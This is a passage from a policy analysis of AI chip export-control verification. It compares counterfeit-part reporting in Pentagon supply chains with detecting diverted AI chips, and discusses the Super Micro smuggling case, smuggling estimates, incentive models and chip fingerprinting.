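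There is also a good deal of evidence that people found fakes and didn't report them. The Defense Logistics Agency, which supplies about 90% of the military's repair parts, filed nine reports in five years. Another Pentagon database held 268 entries that staff had labelled as suspected counterfeits, and GAO could clearly match only 10 of them to a GIDEP report. Some of the other suspicions were probably mistaken, but officials agreed that at least some of the entries should have been reported to GIDEP. The Defense Logistics Agency often reported a part as counterfeit only after a criminal investigation had confirmed it, which could take five to seven years. One contractor, by contrast, said it filed a report at the first indication of a fake.

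ERAI received more than 4,000 reports of suspect electronic parts in roughly the same period, over seven times as many as GIDEP received for parts of every kind. ERAI's figures include commercial suppliers, and GAO did not check whether the figures were reliable, so they do not measure what GIDEP missed. But ERAI and agency officials said much of the difference arose because ERAI keeps the reporting firm's name secret.

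Under-reporting alone does not explain a fall in reports, however. If firms had always reported one fake in five, the total would drop only if there were fewer fakes or firms began reporting a smaller share. The logistics agency filed too few reports in any year to affect the trend much. Livingston's comparison is more useful, because ERAI's data for the same months did not suggest that the threat was shrinking. Most likely, the search through old stock and the amnesty produced a temporary peak, and reporting then fell back to a level that had always been too low. Better purchasing may have lowered it further, but the number of reports cannot show by how much.

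Reporting was also concentrated in a few companies. Three independent distributors and two equipment manufacturers filed 225 of the 526 reports, or 43%. Many more firms read the reports. Industry users accounted for 96% of all downloads, even though agencies had restricted 29 of the government's own 43 reports to government readers.

The number of suspect or substandard parts listed by ERAI has been fairly steady in recent years, apart from a jump in 2024. ERAI listed 768 parts in 2022, 786 in 2023, 1,055 in 2024 (Akhoundov, *2024 Annual Report*) and 748 in 2025. A single batch of 248 parts from the US government accounts for most of the jump, and without it the drop in 2025 would have been only about 7%. Global semiconductor sales grew by more than 25% in 2025. Akhoundov suggests that reports did not keep pace partly because so much of the growth came from high-end AI components, which are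 harder to counterfeit.

Most reports to ERAI don't come from the final buyers. In 2025 independent distributors supplied 48% of them and test laboratories 32%, while manufacturers of finished equipment supplied less than 1%. Equipment manufacturers filed a third of the reports in GIDEP between 2011 and 2015. The comparison is loose because the two databases serve different markets, but it suggests that equipment manufacturers report much less when neither Congress nor the Pentagon is pressing them to.

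### How the law supplied the missing incentive

Levin wanted contractors to pay for replacing suspect parts. In 2010 the Missile Defense Agency had learned of suspect memory chips in the mission computers of its THAAD missiles. Taxpayers paid the nearly $2.7 million it cost to replace them. The committee later argued, in a report quoted by Defense Daily, that letting contractors recover such costs "does not encourage the adoption of aggressive counterfeit avoidance and detection programs."

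Congress agreed, and section 818 moved the cost to contractors. A contractor qualifies for the exception, known as a safe harbour, only if it meets every condition in the Department of Defense's 2016 rule.

1. The contractor has a working system for detecting and avoiding counterfeit parts, and the department has reviewed and approved it.
2. The government supplied the part itself, or the contractor obtained it in accordance with the clause on sources.
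3. The contractor becomes aware of the counterfeit through its own or a subcontractor's testing, through a GIDEP alert or by other means, and gives written notice within 60 days. The notice must go to every contracting officer concerned and to GIDEP. A foreign firm with no US office need not notify GIDEP, and nor must anyone if the part is the subject of a continuing criminal investigation.

The deadline runs from the day the contractor becomes aware of the problem, which could tempt a firm with doubts about a part to avoid inspecting it closely. The first condition counters this by requiring a detection system. The department also commented that a contractor would not count as having discovered a counterfeit if the government had found it first and told the contractor. The final text is less clear on this because it replaced "discovers" with "becomes aware" and allows for "other means".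 Even when a contractor satisfies every condition, officials still decide case by case whether to allow the costs.

The second condition originally covered only parts that the government had supplied, so a contractor that had bought a fake itself would have to pay for the repair if it reported the part. Liability therefore gave contractors a strong reason to avoid fakes, but also a reason to stay silent after buying one. If the repair costs *R* and there is a chance *r* that someone else will expose the fake if the contractor stays silent, reporting costs the contractor *R* for certain, while silence costs *rR* on average. For a $2.7 million repair and a one-in-five chance of exposure, reporting would cost $2.7 million and silence would cost an average of $540,000.

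The amended rule reverses this incentive. A contractor that bought the part properly and reports it within 60 days may recover the $2.7 million, whereas one that stays silent still risks having to pay. L-3 and Boeing would both have missed the deadline by months. This calculation leaves out damage to the firm's reputation and any penalty for breaking the separate duty to report. It also assumes that the contractor has some chance of being caught, since silence costs almost nothing if *r* is close to zero.

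Despite Section 818's protection from lawsuits, some contractors told GAO in 2016 that they could face legal action if a part they had reported turned out to be genuine. Several suggested that GIDEP should hide the name of the reporting firm, as ERAI does. During the amnesty, GIDEP had hidden the supplier's name instead. This brought in more reports but made them harder to use, because buyers often need that name to find the suspect parts in their own stock.

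It is unclear how well the Pentagon enforces the duty to report. When GAO published its 2016 review, the agency that oversees contractors had not yet checked any contracts for compliance with the 2014 rule on counterfeit parts. The Pentagon issued an instruction on overseeing GIDEP in August 2022, and GAO has since closed all four of its recommendations as implemented. But the department's knowledge of its own supply chain is limited. In Defense News' *Fake parts a Pentagon supply chain problem hiding in plain sight* (2022), one official put the number of significant suppliers at 200,000 but could not give a firm total. In May 2026, Senate Judiciary Committee Chairman Grassley (2026) wrote to the Pentagon to ask how many contractors had broken the 60-day rule and what it had done about them.

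Buyers who wanted nothing to do with fakes thus needed financial liability, a legal deadline and protection from lawsuits before they could be expected to report them. A holder of smuggled AI chips has much more to lose by reporting and would need much stronger pressure, but this is only a difference of degree. Detection differs in kind, because an adversarial holder wants the test to give the wrong answer. An honest contractor may skip a test to save money, but it gains nothing from a false result, and BAE's engineers wanted to know why the ice detector had failed. The verifier also cannot wait for a fault to reveal a diverted chip, because the chip works as well in a forbidden data centre as in an approved one.

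## What changes when the holder wants to hide the chip

A holder is adversarial if it stands to gain from the verifier reaching a false conclusion, so a company can be adversarial before it has lied.

### From a fake part to a missing chip

The verifier faces a very different problem when the holder wants to hide the chip. A counterfeiter passes a fake to a buyer, while a holder who diverts a chip removes a genuine one and may leave a decoy in its place.

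| | Counterfeit part | Diverted chip |
|---|---|---|
| The problem | The part is fake | The chip is genuine but in the wrong place or hands |
| Who deceives | The seller | The holder |
| Whom they deceive | The buyer | The verifier |
| Who has the item during the check | The buyer or its laboratory | The holder |
| How long the deception must last | Usually until the seller has been paid | As long as the verifier keeps checking |
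| The verifier's question | Is this part genuine? | Is the genuine chip still here? |

The verifier can examine only the chips that the holder presents. If a chip is gone, the holder could replace it with a genuine chip of the same model borrowed from another shipment. Most tests for counterfeit parts establish what kind of item a part is, so they would expose an empty replica but not a borrowed chip. To catch a borrowed chip, the verifier has to recognise the particular chip that the manufacturer sold.

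The holder may not need a decoy. In the Malaysian case that CNAS relays, the smuggler showed inspectors the real chips and moved them afterwards.

Good results with cooperative holders are also weak evidence that a method will work with hostile ones. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes software that uses power consumption, network traffic and other signs to infer whether a data centre is training AI models. The software was right 95% of the time across ten model designs, but researchers have not systematically tested it against operators who disguise their work.

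### The Super Micro case

In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people associated with Super Micro Computer (Supermicro), a Californian server manufacturer, with conspiring to send restricted AI servers containing Nvidia chips to China. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw was a co-founder, board member and senior vice president. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a manager in the Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was a contractor whom prosecutors describe as a broker and "fixer".

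The main allegations appear in the U.S. Department of Justice press release *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*. Prosecutors say that a Southeast Asian company, which they call Company-1, ordered the servers at the defendants' direction and claimed to be the end user. Super Micro assembled many of them in the United States, sent them to its facilities in Taiwan and then delivered them to Company-1. A logistics firm repacked them in unmarked boxes for shipment to China.

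Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, and prosecutors allege that most, but not necessarily all, of them went to China. The prosecutors say the scheme diverted at least $510 million worth between late April and mid-May 2025.

Super Micro's export compliance team became suspicious. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment, describes the team putting shipments on hold and starting audits as Company-1's orders grew. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to get the holds lifted. Chang is also accused of helping Company-1 control the auditors' access, arranging for a "friendly" auditor, and helping to produce false leases so that Company-1 would seem to have enough data-centre space for its purchases.

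Prosecutors say the conspirators staged thousands of "dummy" servers, non-working physical replicas, for the company's inspections. Some stood in a rented warehouse for an audit in August 2025, when the real servers had already gone to China. The conspirators then used some of the same replicas for a Commerce Department inspection in December. Before that inspection, surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker allegedly moving labels and serial-number stickers onto the replicas and packing them in Super Micro boxes.

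On 8 October 2026, Sun pleaded guilty to four counts of conspiring to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, reports that the plea was part of a deal with prosecutors and that a judge will sentence him in September 2027. However, the account of the warehouse and the audits comes from the indictment, and Sun's plea does not prove the allegations against the other two men.

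Liaw has pleaded not guilty. The court moved his trial from November 2026 to March 2027 after his lawyer disclosed that Super Micro had received a grand jury subpoena. The lawyer said that the company's response could produce documents that matter to the defence (Rubenfeld, 2026, *Supermicro co-founder's US trial delayed after company receives subpoena*). Chang has not appeared in court.

Supermicro is not a defendant, and it said in *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) that the alleged conduct violated its policies and compliance controls. Gerut reports in *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme* (2026) that an investigation led by the company's independent directors found no evidence that current senior managers knew of the scheme.

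If the allegations are true, they show that a non-working replica can pass an inspection that consists of counting boxes and reading serial numbers, because a serial number sticker doesn't prove that the server it is stuck to is real. Switching on a few servers would have exposed the replicas, especially if the inspectors had chosen the servers at random.

The case also differs from an ordinary counterfeit sale, where the cheated buyer wants the truth to come out and can help the verifier. Here the buyer and a senior executive of the seller were allegedly working together, so only the compliance team and the government had any reason to look. They could not rely on paper records, because the conspirators were allegedly falsifying them. Gerut notes that an earlier internal investigation, in 2024, reviewed 11 export transactions and found no sign of diversion, although court records indicate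 that the alleged scheme was already under way. That review may not have included Company-1's orders.

The news site The Information had already reported on decoys a year before the Commerce Department inspected Company-1's warehouse. Its December 2024 investigation, which Allen quotes in the 2025 *Written Testimony* to the House science committee, found that smugglers who knew an inspection was coming had copied the serial numbers of servers already in China and attached them to other servers.

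### How many chips smugglers have moved

*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), calls it "indisputable" that AI chips are being diverted to China and other unauthorised countries, but says the exact volume is unknown.

*Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends, gives the most detailed estimate of chip smuggling into China. Its median estimate is that smugglers had moved the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip, into the country by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median number of physical chips is lower, at about 466,000, because some were newer and more powerful than the H100. The smuggled chips would make up roughly a third of China's AI computing power and 3% of the world's.

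Epoch AI estimated this figure in two ways. It first took the cases that prosecutors and journalists had made public, which totalled nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, then adjusted the total down for false or exaggerated allegations and up for undetected smuggling. This gave a median of about 530,000. It also multiplied the estimated number of grey-market sellers in China by the number of chips each was likely to sell, which gave a median of about 700,000.

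Both methods rely on investigative reporting and may count some of the same chips, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. The first also depends on an assumption about how much smuggling becomes publicly known. Epoch AI chose a median of 25%, guided partly by research on tax evasion and corporate fraud, and allowed for a range of 10% to 80%. If all 300,000 publicly reported H100-equivalents had reached China, the total would be 375,000 at 80% and 3 million at 10%.

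Two alleged schemes make up nearly 90% of the total in the public cases: Super Micro, with about 141,000 H100-equivalents, and Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company, with about 111,000. The Megaspeed figure comes from a gap in its stock. Megaspeed reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 at the sites it checked. This gap doesn't show where the missing chips went, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none reached China.

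The Malaysian government has not settled the question. *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026) reports that in November Malaysia's trade ministry was checking whether chips brought into the country had left. The ministry denied having cleared Megaspeed or its Malaysian subsidiary, and the prime minister said there had been no indication that Megaspeed had moved Nvidia chips out of Malaysia.

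Other estimates are similar and equally uncertain. CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025) gives a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips for 2024 alone. Epoch AI's median estimate for that year is 169,000, but Epoch borrowed part of its method from the CNAS researchers, so the two estimates are not independent.

Trade statistics offer a more independent check. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* compares Chinese and Malaysian records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smuggling would explain the difference, though customs agencies can also disagree for innocent reasons, such as classifying the same goods differently.

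Smuggling attempts have continued since the period these estimates cover. In October 2026, Malaysia announced that it had intercepted $12.2 million worth of servers with AI chips declared as electrical components, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). Around the start of that month, US prosecutors charged a California man with sending $300 million worth of AI servers to China, Constantin reports.

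### When evasion pays

A holder who considers diverting chips is weighing a profit against the chance of a penalty. Let *G* be the gain if the diversion succeeds, *F* the penalty if the verifier detects it, *p* the probability of detection, and *e* the cost of evading the controls, such as the price of replicas and false documents. The holder keeps *G* with probability 1 − *p*, pays *F* with probability *p*, and spends *e* either way. Evasion pays when

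(1 − *p*)*G* − *pF* − *e* > 0.

Rearranging this gives the detection rate below which evasion is profitable:

*p* < (*G* − *e*)/(*G* + *F*).

Suppose *G* is $100,000 and *F* is $400,000. A very small operation could plausibly gain that much. Several cases listed by Epoch AI imply a manufacturer's price of about $25,000 per H100, and smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the original price. At double the price, four chips would bring in an extra $100,000. If evasion costs nothing, the break-even detection rate is 100,000/500,000, or 20%. If it costs $20,000, the rate falls to 80,000/500,000, or 16%.

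A verifier can therefore deter this holder either by catching more diversions or by making evasion more expensive. CSET expects location verification to do some of both, since it would generate leads for investigators and force smugglers to spend money getting around it. But how much smuggling the extra cost would deter is "unknowable", Jacob Feldgoise, one of the report's authors, told Tavenner, in *Should We Track AI Chips?*

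A holder can also make diversion profitable by spending money on evasion. Suppose a holder who takes no precautions has a 30% chance of being caught and would lose $50,000 on average from diversion. If $20,000 worth of replicas cuts that chance to 10%, the same diversion makes an average profit of $30,000. With these values of *G* and *F*, spending $20,000 is worthwhile whenever it lowers the chance of being caught by more than four percentage points.

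The formula assumes that the verifier catches the holder in time to take away the gain. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors announced charges about ten months after the shipments of April and May 2025. If the smuggler has already been paid and can keep or hide the money, evasion pays when *G* − *pF* − *e* > 0. Slow enforcement then has to catch more people to have the same effect, because the break-even detection rate rises to 25% when evasion is free and 20% when it costs $20,000.

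Epoch AI's median detection rate of 25% can't be compared directly with these thresholds, because it is the share of smuggled computing power that has come to light, including through news reports, and not everyone whom a journalist exposes will be penalized. A 25% chance of a penalty would deter the holder in the original example. But if only half of the detected smuggling led to a penalty, the effective rate would be 12.5%, and evasion would be profitable again. Epoch AI's range is also too wide to show whether smuggling is profitable on average.

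The penalty is just as uncertain. Liaw faces up to 20 years in prison if convicted, but prosecutors cannot punish defendants who are out of reach, and a front company may have few assets to seize. If *F* is effectively zero, the holder in the example who spends $20,000 on evasion would profit at any detection rate below 80%.

Governments also influence *G*. A stricter export rule makes chips scarcer in the restricted country, which can raise their resale price and make smuggling more attractive. In April 2025, the United States added a licence requirement for the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier rules. Smugglers moved more than $1 billion worth of AI chips into China between April and July, according to a Financial Times investigation cited by Epoch AI. Epoch AI thinks changes in the controls partly explain why smuggling grew in 2025.

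### Most holders are ordinary companies

One objection to designing rules around adversarial holders is that most chips belong to cloud companies with nothing to hide. Epoch AI's estimates support this, putting the share of the world's AI computing power that has been smuggled into China at only 3%.

Suspicion can also do these companies serious harm. Teoh reports that when the allegations against Megaspeed drew new attention in November 2026, Malaysia's YTL Power, whose parent group is one of Nvidia's cloud partners, lost an eighth of its market value in a week as investors tried to work out how much business it did with Megaspeed. Bankers said about half of the financing deals for planned Malaysian data centres had stalled. One said "no lender will touch you" once the United States starts investigating your company.

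Having Chinese customers does not make a company a smuggler either. Industry sources estimate that about half of Malaysia's data-centre capacity serves the Chinese market, and US rules generally allow Chinese customers to rent computing power abroad. But a front company can look much like a legitimate one from outside. Company-1 allegedly had orders, leases and a warehouse full of what appeared to be servers. Malaysia does not require data centres to disclose their end users, although Nvidia asks its cloud partners for some information about their customers.

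The argument for checking everyone therefore holds even if most holders are honest, because the verifier can't identify the dishonest ones beforehand and each of them can move many chips. If the allegations against Super Micro's associates and Megaspeed are accurate, those two schemes diverted far more computing power than all the other known cases combined. A verifier could be right about 98 of every 100 companies it trusts and still miss most of the smuggled chips.

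The rarity of smugglers should affect how a verifier responds to an alarm. Suppose 20 of 1,000 holders are diverting chips, and a check flags 90% of them along with 5% of the honest holders. It would flag 18 smugglers and 49 honest companies, so nearly three-quarters of the alarms would be false. The verifier should therefore respond to an alarm by visiting the data centre rather than cutting off its supply of chips.

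### Counterfeiters were adversaries too

Anti-counterfeiting methods have also worked in adversarial settings. Inspectors of electronic parts have spent years dealing with counterfeiters who adapt to each new test.

Those opponents, however, were usually sellers, who lose control of a part once the buyer has it and can test it at leisure. The holder of a tracked chip keeps control of it, and may learn when inspectors are coming, prepare what they will see, control where they go and move the chips after they leave. In the Super Micro case, the alleged conspirators had time to reuse decoys from one inspection at the next.

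A deceived buyer can also give the verifier the invoice, the seller's name and the rest of the batch. A holder that has diverted its chips won't willingly provide any of these, and neither will a dishonest reseller that supplied them.

Much of the laboratory work could still be useful. A technician who can detect a resurfaced chip package might also notice an altered server label, if they get to examine it. But under a tracking rule, the verifier can no longer rely on a buyer who has the item and is willing to hand it over. The verifier needs either a right to inspect or a check that works while the holder keeps the chip.

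Counterfeit controls have faced this problem on a smaller scale. Guin and colleagues describe a dishonest system integrator that holds the fake parts itself and wants them to pass as genuine. But the integrator still has to deliver the finished product to a customer, who can test it. A smuggler's customer has no reason to report that the chips arrived in China.

### The final user still wants a genuine chip

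Like an honest buyer, that customer wants a real chip in good condition. Someone who pays twice the normal price for a smuggled chip has no court that would enforce US export rules on their behalf if it turns out to be fake or worn out. They might therefore welcome an authenticity check even if they don't want to register the chip.

Researchers at CNAS (2025) searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for export-controlled chips. Sellers who gave stock figures claimed an average of about 1,200 processors per server listing and 400 per listing of individual cards. Together, the listings implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. The researchers considered the data patchy and probably unreliable, and grey-market buyers have good reason to be just as wary of sellers' claims.

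The condition that makes testing worthwhile for honest buyers also applies to buyers of smuggled chips. If a smuggled chip costs $50,000 and one in 50 is a worthless fake, a buyer who doesn't test loses an average of $1,000 per chip, so a reliable test is worthwhile if it costs less than that. Selling export-controlled chips is not illegal within China, as Epoch AI notes, so a buyer there could have them tested fairly openly.

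The buyer may still not help the verifier. A test that compares a chip with a published specification, without contacting anyone, would satisfy the buyer, but the verifier would learn nothing from it. A test that sends the chip's identity to the manufacturer over the internet may also reveal that a chip sold to a company in Malaysia is now in China. The buyer then has to weigh the risk of getting a fake against the risk of exposing the supplier or losing access to the manufacturer's services. Many would probably prefer to buy from a smuggler they trust.

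An anonymous authenticity test could help smugglers. If buyers expect one chip in five to be a worthless fake, an untested chip that would be worth $50,000 if genuine is worth only $40,000 to them. A free and reliable test would remove that discount and could add up to $10,000 to the price of each genuine smuggled chip, which would raise *G* in the evasion condition.

A smuggler may satisfy an inspector with a decoy, but the customer needs a real, working processor, and this still limits what the smuggler can do to the chip. If an identifying feature is so closely tied to the chip's circuits that removing it would damage performance, the smuggler has to leave it in place.

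### Four kinds of holder

It helps to distinguish compliant, careless, commercially evasive and state-backed holders, since each would respond differently to the same rule. Two categories, cooperative and adversarial, are often too crude for deciding what to do about a holder.

A **compliant** holder keeps its chips where it is allowed to and reports changes accurately. It gains nothing if a check reaches a false conclusion and, as the Malaysian companies found, can lose a lot if it is wrongly suspected. It may still object to a check that is expensive, interrupts its work or reveals its customers' business. Offering it something in return could make it more willing to accept the check.

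A **careless** holder has no plan to deceive anyone but may not know where all its chips are. It might forget to report a move between buildings, or sell old servers without checking the buyer carefully. Feldgoise told Tavenner that AI chips often pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before they reach the end user. A mistake at any of these steps can make the record inaccurate. At first, the verifier may be unable to tell carelessness from smuggling, because in both cases a chip is missing from its recorded location.

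The holder's response often helps distinguish a careless company from a smuggler. A careless company can usually search its buildings, correct its records or name the firm that bought the servers, while a smuggler has to invent an explanation or produce a decoy. But if the penalty for an honest mistake is as large as the penalty for diversion, a careless holder has a reason to hide the mistake. The Pentagon's original cost rule created a similar problem by making contractors pay for counterfeits they had bought even if they reported them.

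A **commercially evasive** holder diverts chips for money, so the evasion condition describes it best. It weighs the profit against the penalty and the chance of being caught, and may turn to another business if the expected penalty outweighs the profit. A compliant company can also move into this group, for example if it is running out of money and the resale price of its servers doubles.

A state-backed holder is harder to deter. A government may want the chips for military or strategic reasons that have no market price, so *G* is very large. It can afford expensive methods of evasion, so a high *e* is less of an obstacle, and it may be able to protect its agents from prosecution, so *F* may be close to zero. A verifier might not be able to deter such a holder at any realistic detection rate.

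Detection can still be valuable in this case, because the other side can respond to what it learns. Ansari, who divides adversaries into commercial, non-state and nation-state actors, argues that hardware for governing AI should be tamper-evident instead of absolutely tamper-proof. Interference with tamper-evident hardware leaves a detectable trace, whereas tamper-resistant hardware is difficult to interfere with. Ansari compares this standard with the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors verify what countries do with nuclear material. A government with enough time and money may defeat almost any lock, but its treaty partners would know from a broken seal that something was wrong, if they could inspect it.

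## Identifying a chip when its holder may falsify the answer

A manufacturer can make a chip distinguishable from others of the same model by printing a serial number on it, adding a covert mark to its surface, storing a secret key inside it, or recording its device fingerprint. The fingerprint is a measurable response that comes from random differences in manufacturing. All four methods can help a buyer avoid fakes, but they differ widely in how well they resist deception by a holder who has unlimited time with the chip.

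| | What a successful check proves | Who performs the check | What a holder with unlimited time can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed serial number | A label with that number is there | Anyone who can see the chip | Copy it, move it or remove it |
| Covert surface mark | The marked surface is genuine | An inspector who has the chip and a way to read the mark | Remove it, even if copying it is very hard |
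| Secret key | Whatever replied has the key | The verifier, remotely | Possibly extract the key and use it elsewhere |
| Device fingerprint | Whatever replied behaves like that chip | The verifier, remotely or on site | Possibly learn to simulate the chip |

### Why a mark that is hard to copy can still fail

Counterfeiters can forge both printed serial numbers and the numbers that manufacturers write inside a chip by burning tiny fuses, according to *Can EDA Combat the Rise of Electronic Counterfeiting?* (Koushanfar, Fazzari and colleagues, 2012). Storing a number inside the chip adds little protection on its own, because anyone who has read it once can repeat it. In the Super Micro case, the conspirators allegedly needed only stickers to pass off replicas as real servers.

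A covert mark is harder to reproduce. John Hallman of OneSpin Solutions told Semiconductor Engineering about attempts, roughly a decade earlier, to attach DNA tags to electronic parts. Such a tag carries a DNA sequence that a laboratory can read but a forger would struggle to match.

Such a mark works well for a buyer because the buyer can refuse any part that lacks it, and a counterfeiter will find it difficult to produce. A smuggler only has to remove the mark, which is usually much easier than forging it, and the smuggler's customer wants a working processor and won't mind that the mark is gone. The smuggler can also leave the mark in place and not show the chip to the inspector, in which case even a sophisticated mark goes unread.

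A tracking rule has to treat a missing chip as a failed check. But chips also break, which gives a dishonest holder an excuse. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) cites Meta's account of training Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s. Training stopped 466 times in 54 days, and Meta traced 78% of the unexpected interruptions to confirmed hardware faults. Most faults probably don't destroy a chip, but a company with thousands of chips can plausibly report a few of them as dead or lost.

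The verifier can ask to see broken chips. A broken chip may be unable to respond to an electronic check, but a covert mark can still help an inspector tell it from a replica.

### Challenge and response

A label gives the same reading every time, so a copy of the reading will pass the same check. Challenge and response avoids this by requiring a different answer at each check. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) proposes a version for AI chips that uses device fingerprints.

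1. **Registration.** Before the chip goes on sale, someone the verifier trusts runs a fingerprinting program on it many times, giving the program a set of random numbers called seeds. They record the chip's answer to each seed.
2. **Challenge.** After the sale, the verifier picks a seed it has not yet used for that chip and sends it to the holder's system.
3. **Reply.** The chip runs the program with that seed, and the system returns the result.
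4. **Comparison.** The verifier compares the result with the recorded answer for the same chip and seed, and accepts it if the two are close enough.

If the manufacturer had recorded only one answer for each chip, the verifier would have to request that same answer at every check. A holder could save the answer at the first check, send the chip abroad, and pass every later check by having an ordinary computer return the saved copy.

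A fresh seed makes the saved copy useless if the holder can't predict the seed or run every possible seed in advance. Each run took about 2.9 seconds in Tee and Happel's tests. If the seeds were 32-bit numbers, one chip would need nearly 400 years to run all of the about 4.3 billion possible seeds.

The verifier has a limited supply of seeds too, because it can use only seeds for which it has already recorded the chip's answer. Checking a chip once a week for five years would take 260 seeds. Tee and Happel registered each chip with eight runs per seed, so at that rate registration would occupy a chip for about an hour and 40 minutes. Registering enough seeds for daily checks would take nearly 12 hours. The verifier would also have to guard the register, since anyone who stole it could answer for any chip on it.

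If the chip holds a private key, the verifier doesn't need a stock of recorded answers. The chip uses the key to sign a random number from the verifier, and the verifier checks the signature with the matching public key. The verifier can repeat this as often as it likes, and a thief gains nothing by stealing the public key. Nvidia's H100 already has keys that the manufacturer fused into it, as Ansari notes, so this method requires less new development than fingerprinting.

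But a private key is only a number, so a holder who extracts it can copy it to another device, which will then pass every check as the original chip. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) calls protecting the key the main security issue for chips that report their own location.

Under a tracking rule, the company that owns the data center may be the attacker, and chip makers did not design today's protections for that case. According to a RAND report that Ansari quotes, the H100's security features are meant for cloud computing, where many customers share the same machines, and "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack". The likely attacker in cloud computing is a remote customer, and the data center's owner wants the chip to stay secure.

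An identity check doesn't show where the chip is, so a location check also has to time the reply.

### What the GPU fingerprinting study found

Electronics researchers have long looked for ways to recognise individual chips by their manufacturing differences. They call a component that does this a physically unclonable function. Koushanfar and colleagues define it as a component whose response to a challenge should be quick to obtain but hard to model or reproduce. This is attractive for chip tracking because there may be no stored key for a holder to extract.

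Some fingerprints identify a chip's model but not the individual chip. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, a 2026 paper, describes one based on small numerical differences between different kinds of GPU doing the same arithmetic. This could expose a cheaper model standing in for an expensive one, but not a borrowed chip of the right model. Koushanfar and colleagues point out that the watermarks designers hide in a chip's circuitry have the same limitation, because every chip made to that design has the same watermark.

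Tee and Happel set out to identify individual GPUs using only software. Their program makes the processing units inside a GPU race to add one to a shared counter. The number each unit reads shows its place in the queue, and small hardware differences make the order vary from one GPU to another. A seed determines which part of each unit competes in a round and how long it waits, so a new seed produces a new pattern.

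They tested the program on 24 Nvidia H200 GPUs, which they rented through the cloud provider vast.ai. They ran it ten times on each GPU with each of two seeds, for a total of 480 runs. To measure how far apart two fingerprints *x* and *y* were, they added up the differences between corresponding numbers, ignoring the signs:

*d* = Σ|*x*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ|.

For each GPU and seed, eight of the ten runs served as the register and the other two as later checks. The calculation was then repeated for the other ways of dividing the runs. A check succeeded if the nearest fingerprint in the register came from the same GPU.

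A single run identified the right GPU 98.8% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 97.3% to 99.5%. Random guessing would have been right about 4% of the time. When Tee and Happel used the better match from a pair of runs, the success rate rose to 100%, with an interval of 98.5% to 100%. In a separate test of eight GPUs and 16 seeds, different seeds produced clearly different fingerprints, as the protection against replay requires.

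These are good results for a first attempt, but the test was easier than a real inspection. Every GPU was in the register, so the program only had to find the nearest match. A verifier also has to reject chips that are not in the register, so it must decide how close a match has to be. Tee and Happel did not measure how often an unregistered chip would pass.

The test was also small, so the confidence interval for paired runs still includes error rates of up to 1.5%. If 1.2% of single-run checks failed in a fleet of 100,000 chips, each round would produce 1,200 false alarms about honest holders. Tee and Happel expect that telling more chips apart would require more fingerprints from each one, which would lengthen registration.

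It is also unclear whether a fingerprint stays the same as a chip ages, changes temperature, or is transported and restarted. Koushanfar and colleagues describe one form of ageing, in which the voltage needed to switch a transistor on rises with use and slows the circuit. The rise is roughly proportional to the fourth root of time, so at a constant temperature and voltage, more than a third of the change over five years would happen in the first month. If some parts of a GPU slowed more than others, the order in which they finish the race could change, and it would change fastest just after registration. Running each chip for a few weeks before registering it might help, but would delay its sale. Tee and Happel suggest modelling the changes or registering each chip under a range of conditions.

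The least certain part is whether a holder could simulate the chip. The method is secure only if nobody can compute the right answer in time without the chip, and Tee and Happel say that showing this would probably take several rounds of trying to break the method. Because the inner workings of GPUs are proprietary, they developed the program largely by trial and error. They therefore can't point to a feature of the design that would make imitation hard, and a holder with inside knowledge of the chip might find imitation easier than they would.

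The suggested remedy is to have many different fingerprinting programs, so that a holder who has defeated the known ones could still be caught by one held in reserve. This could be a strong deterrent, but the verifier can't use a program on a chip without a trustworthy record of that chip's answers to it. The manufacturer would therefore have to run the reserve programs, as well as the known ones, before selling the chip.

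### Tamper evidence and tamper resistance

Keys and fingerprints both depend on what a holder can do to the chip. Tamper resistance makes the chip harder to interfere with, while tamper evidence shows that someone has interfered with it. A steel case with no seal could be very hard to open, yet show no sign that an expert had opened and closed it. A paper seal is easy to break, but an inspector who finds it torn knows that someone has been inside.

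Tamper evidence is generally the cheaper of the two, but it only helps if someone inspects it. Petrie and Aarne suggest adapting the seals and round-the-clock cameras that inspectors use to monitor nuclear material, and note that data centres usually have cameras already. Some Cold War seals can apparently be defeated, but it would be difficult to do this undetected to a large share of the chips in a data centre.

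*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes hardware that reacts to interference, called flexHEGs. Each AI chip would share a secure enclosure with a second "guarantee processor", which would monitor the data going in and out of the chip and sign statements about the chip that others can check. If sensors detected an attempt to open the enclosure, the system would erase the private key it uses for signing. It could also disable the chip permanently by blowing a large number of microscopic fuses.

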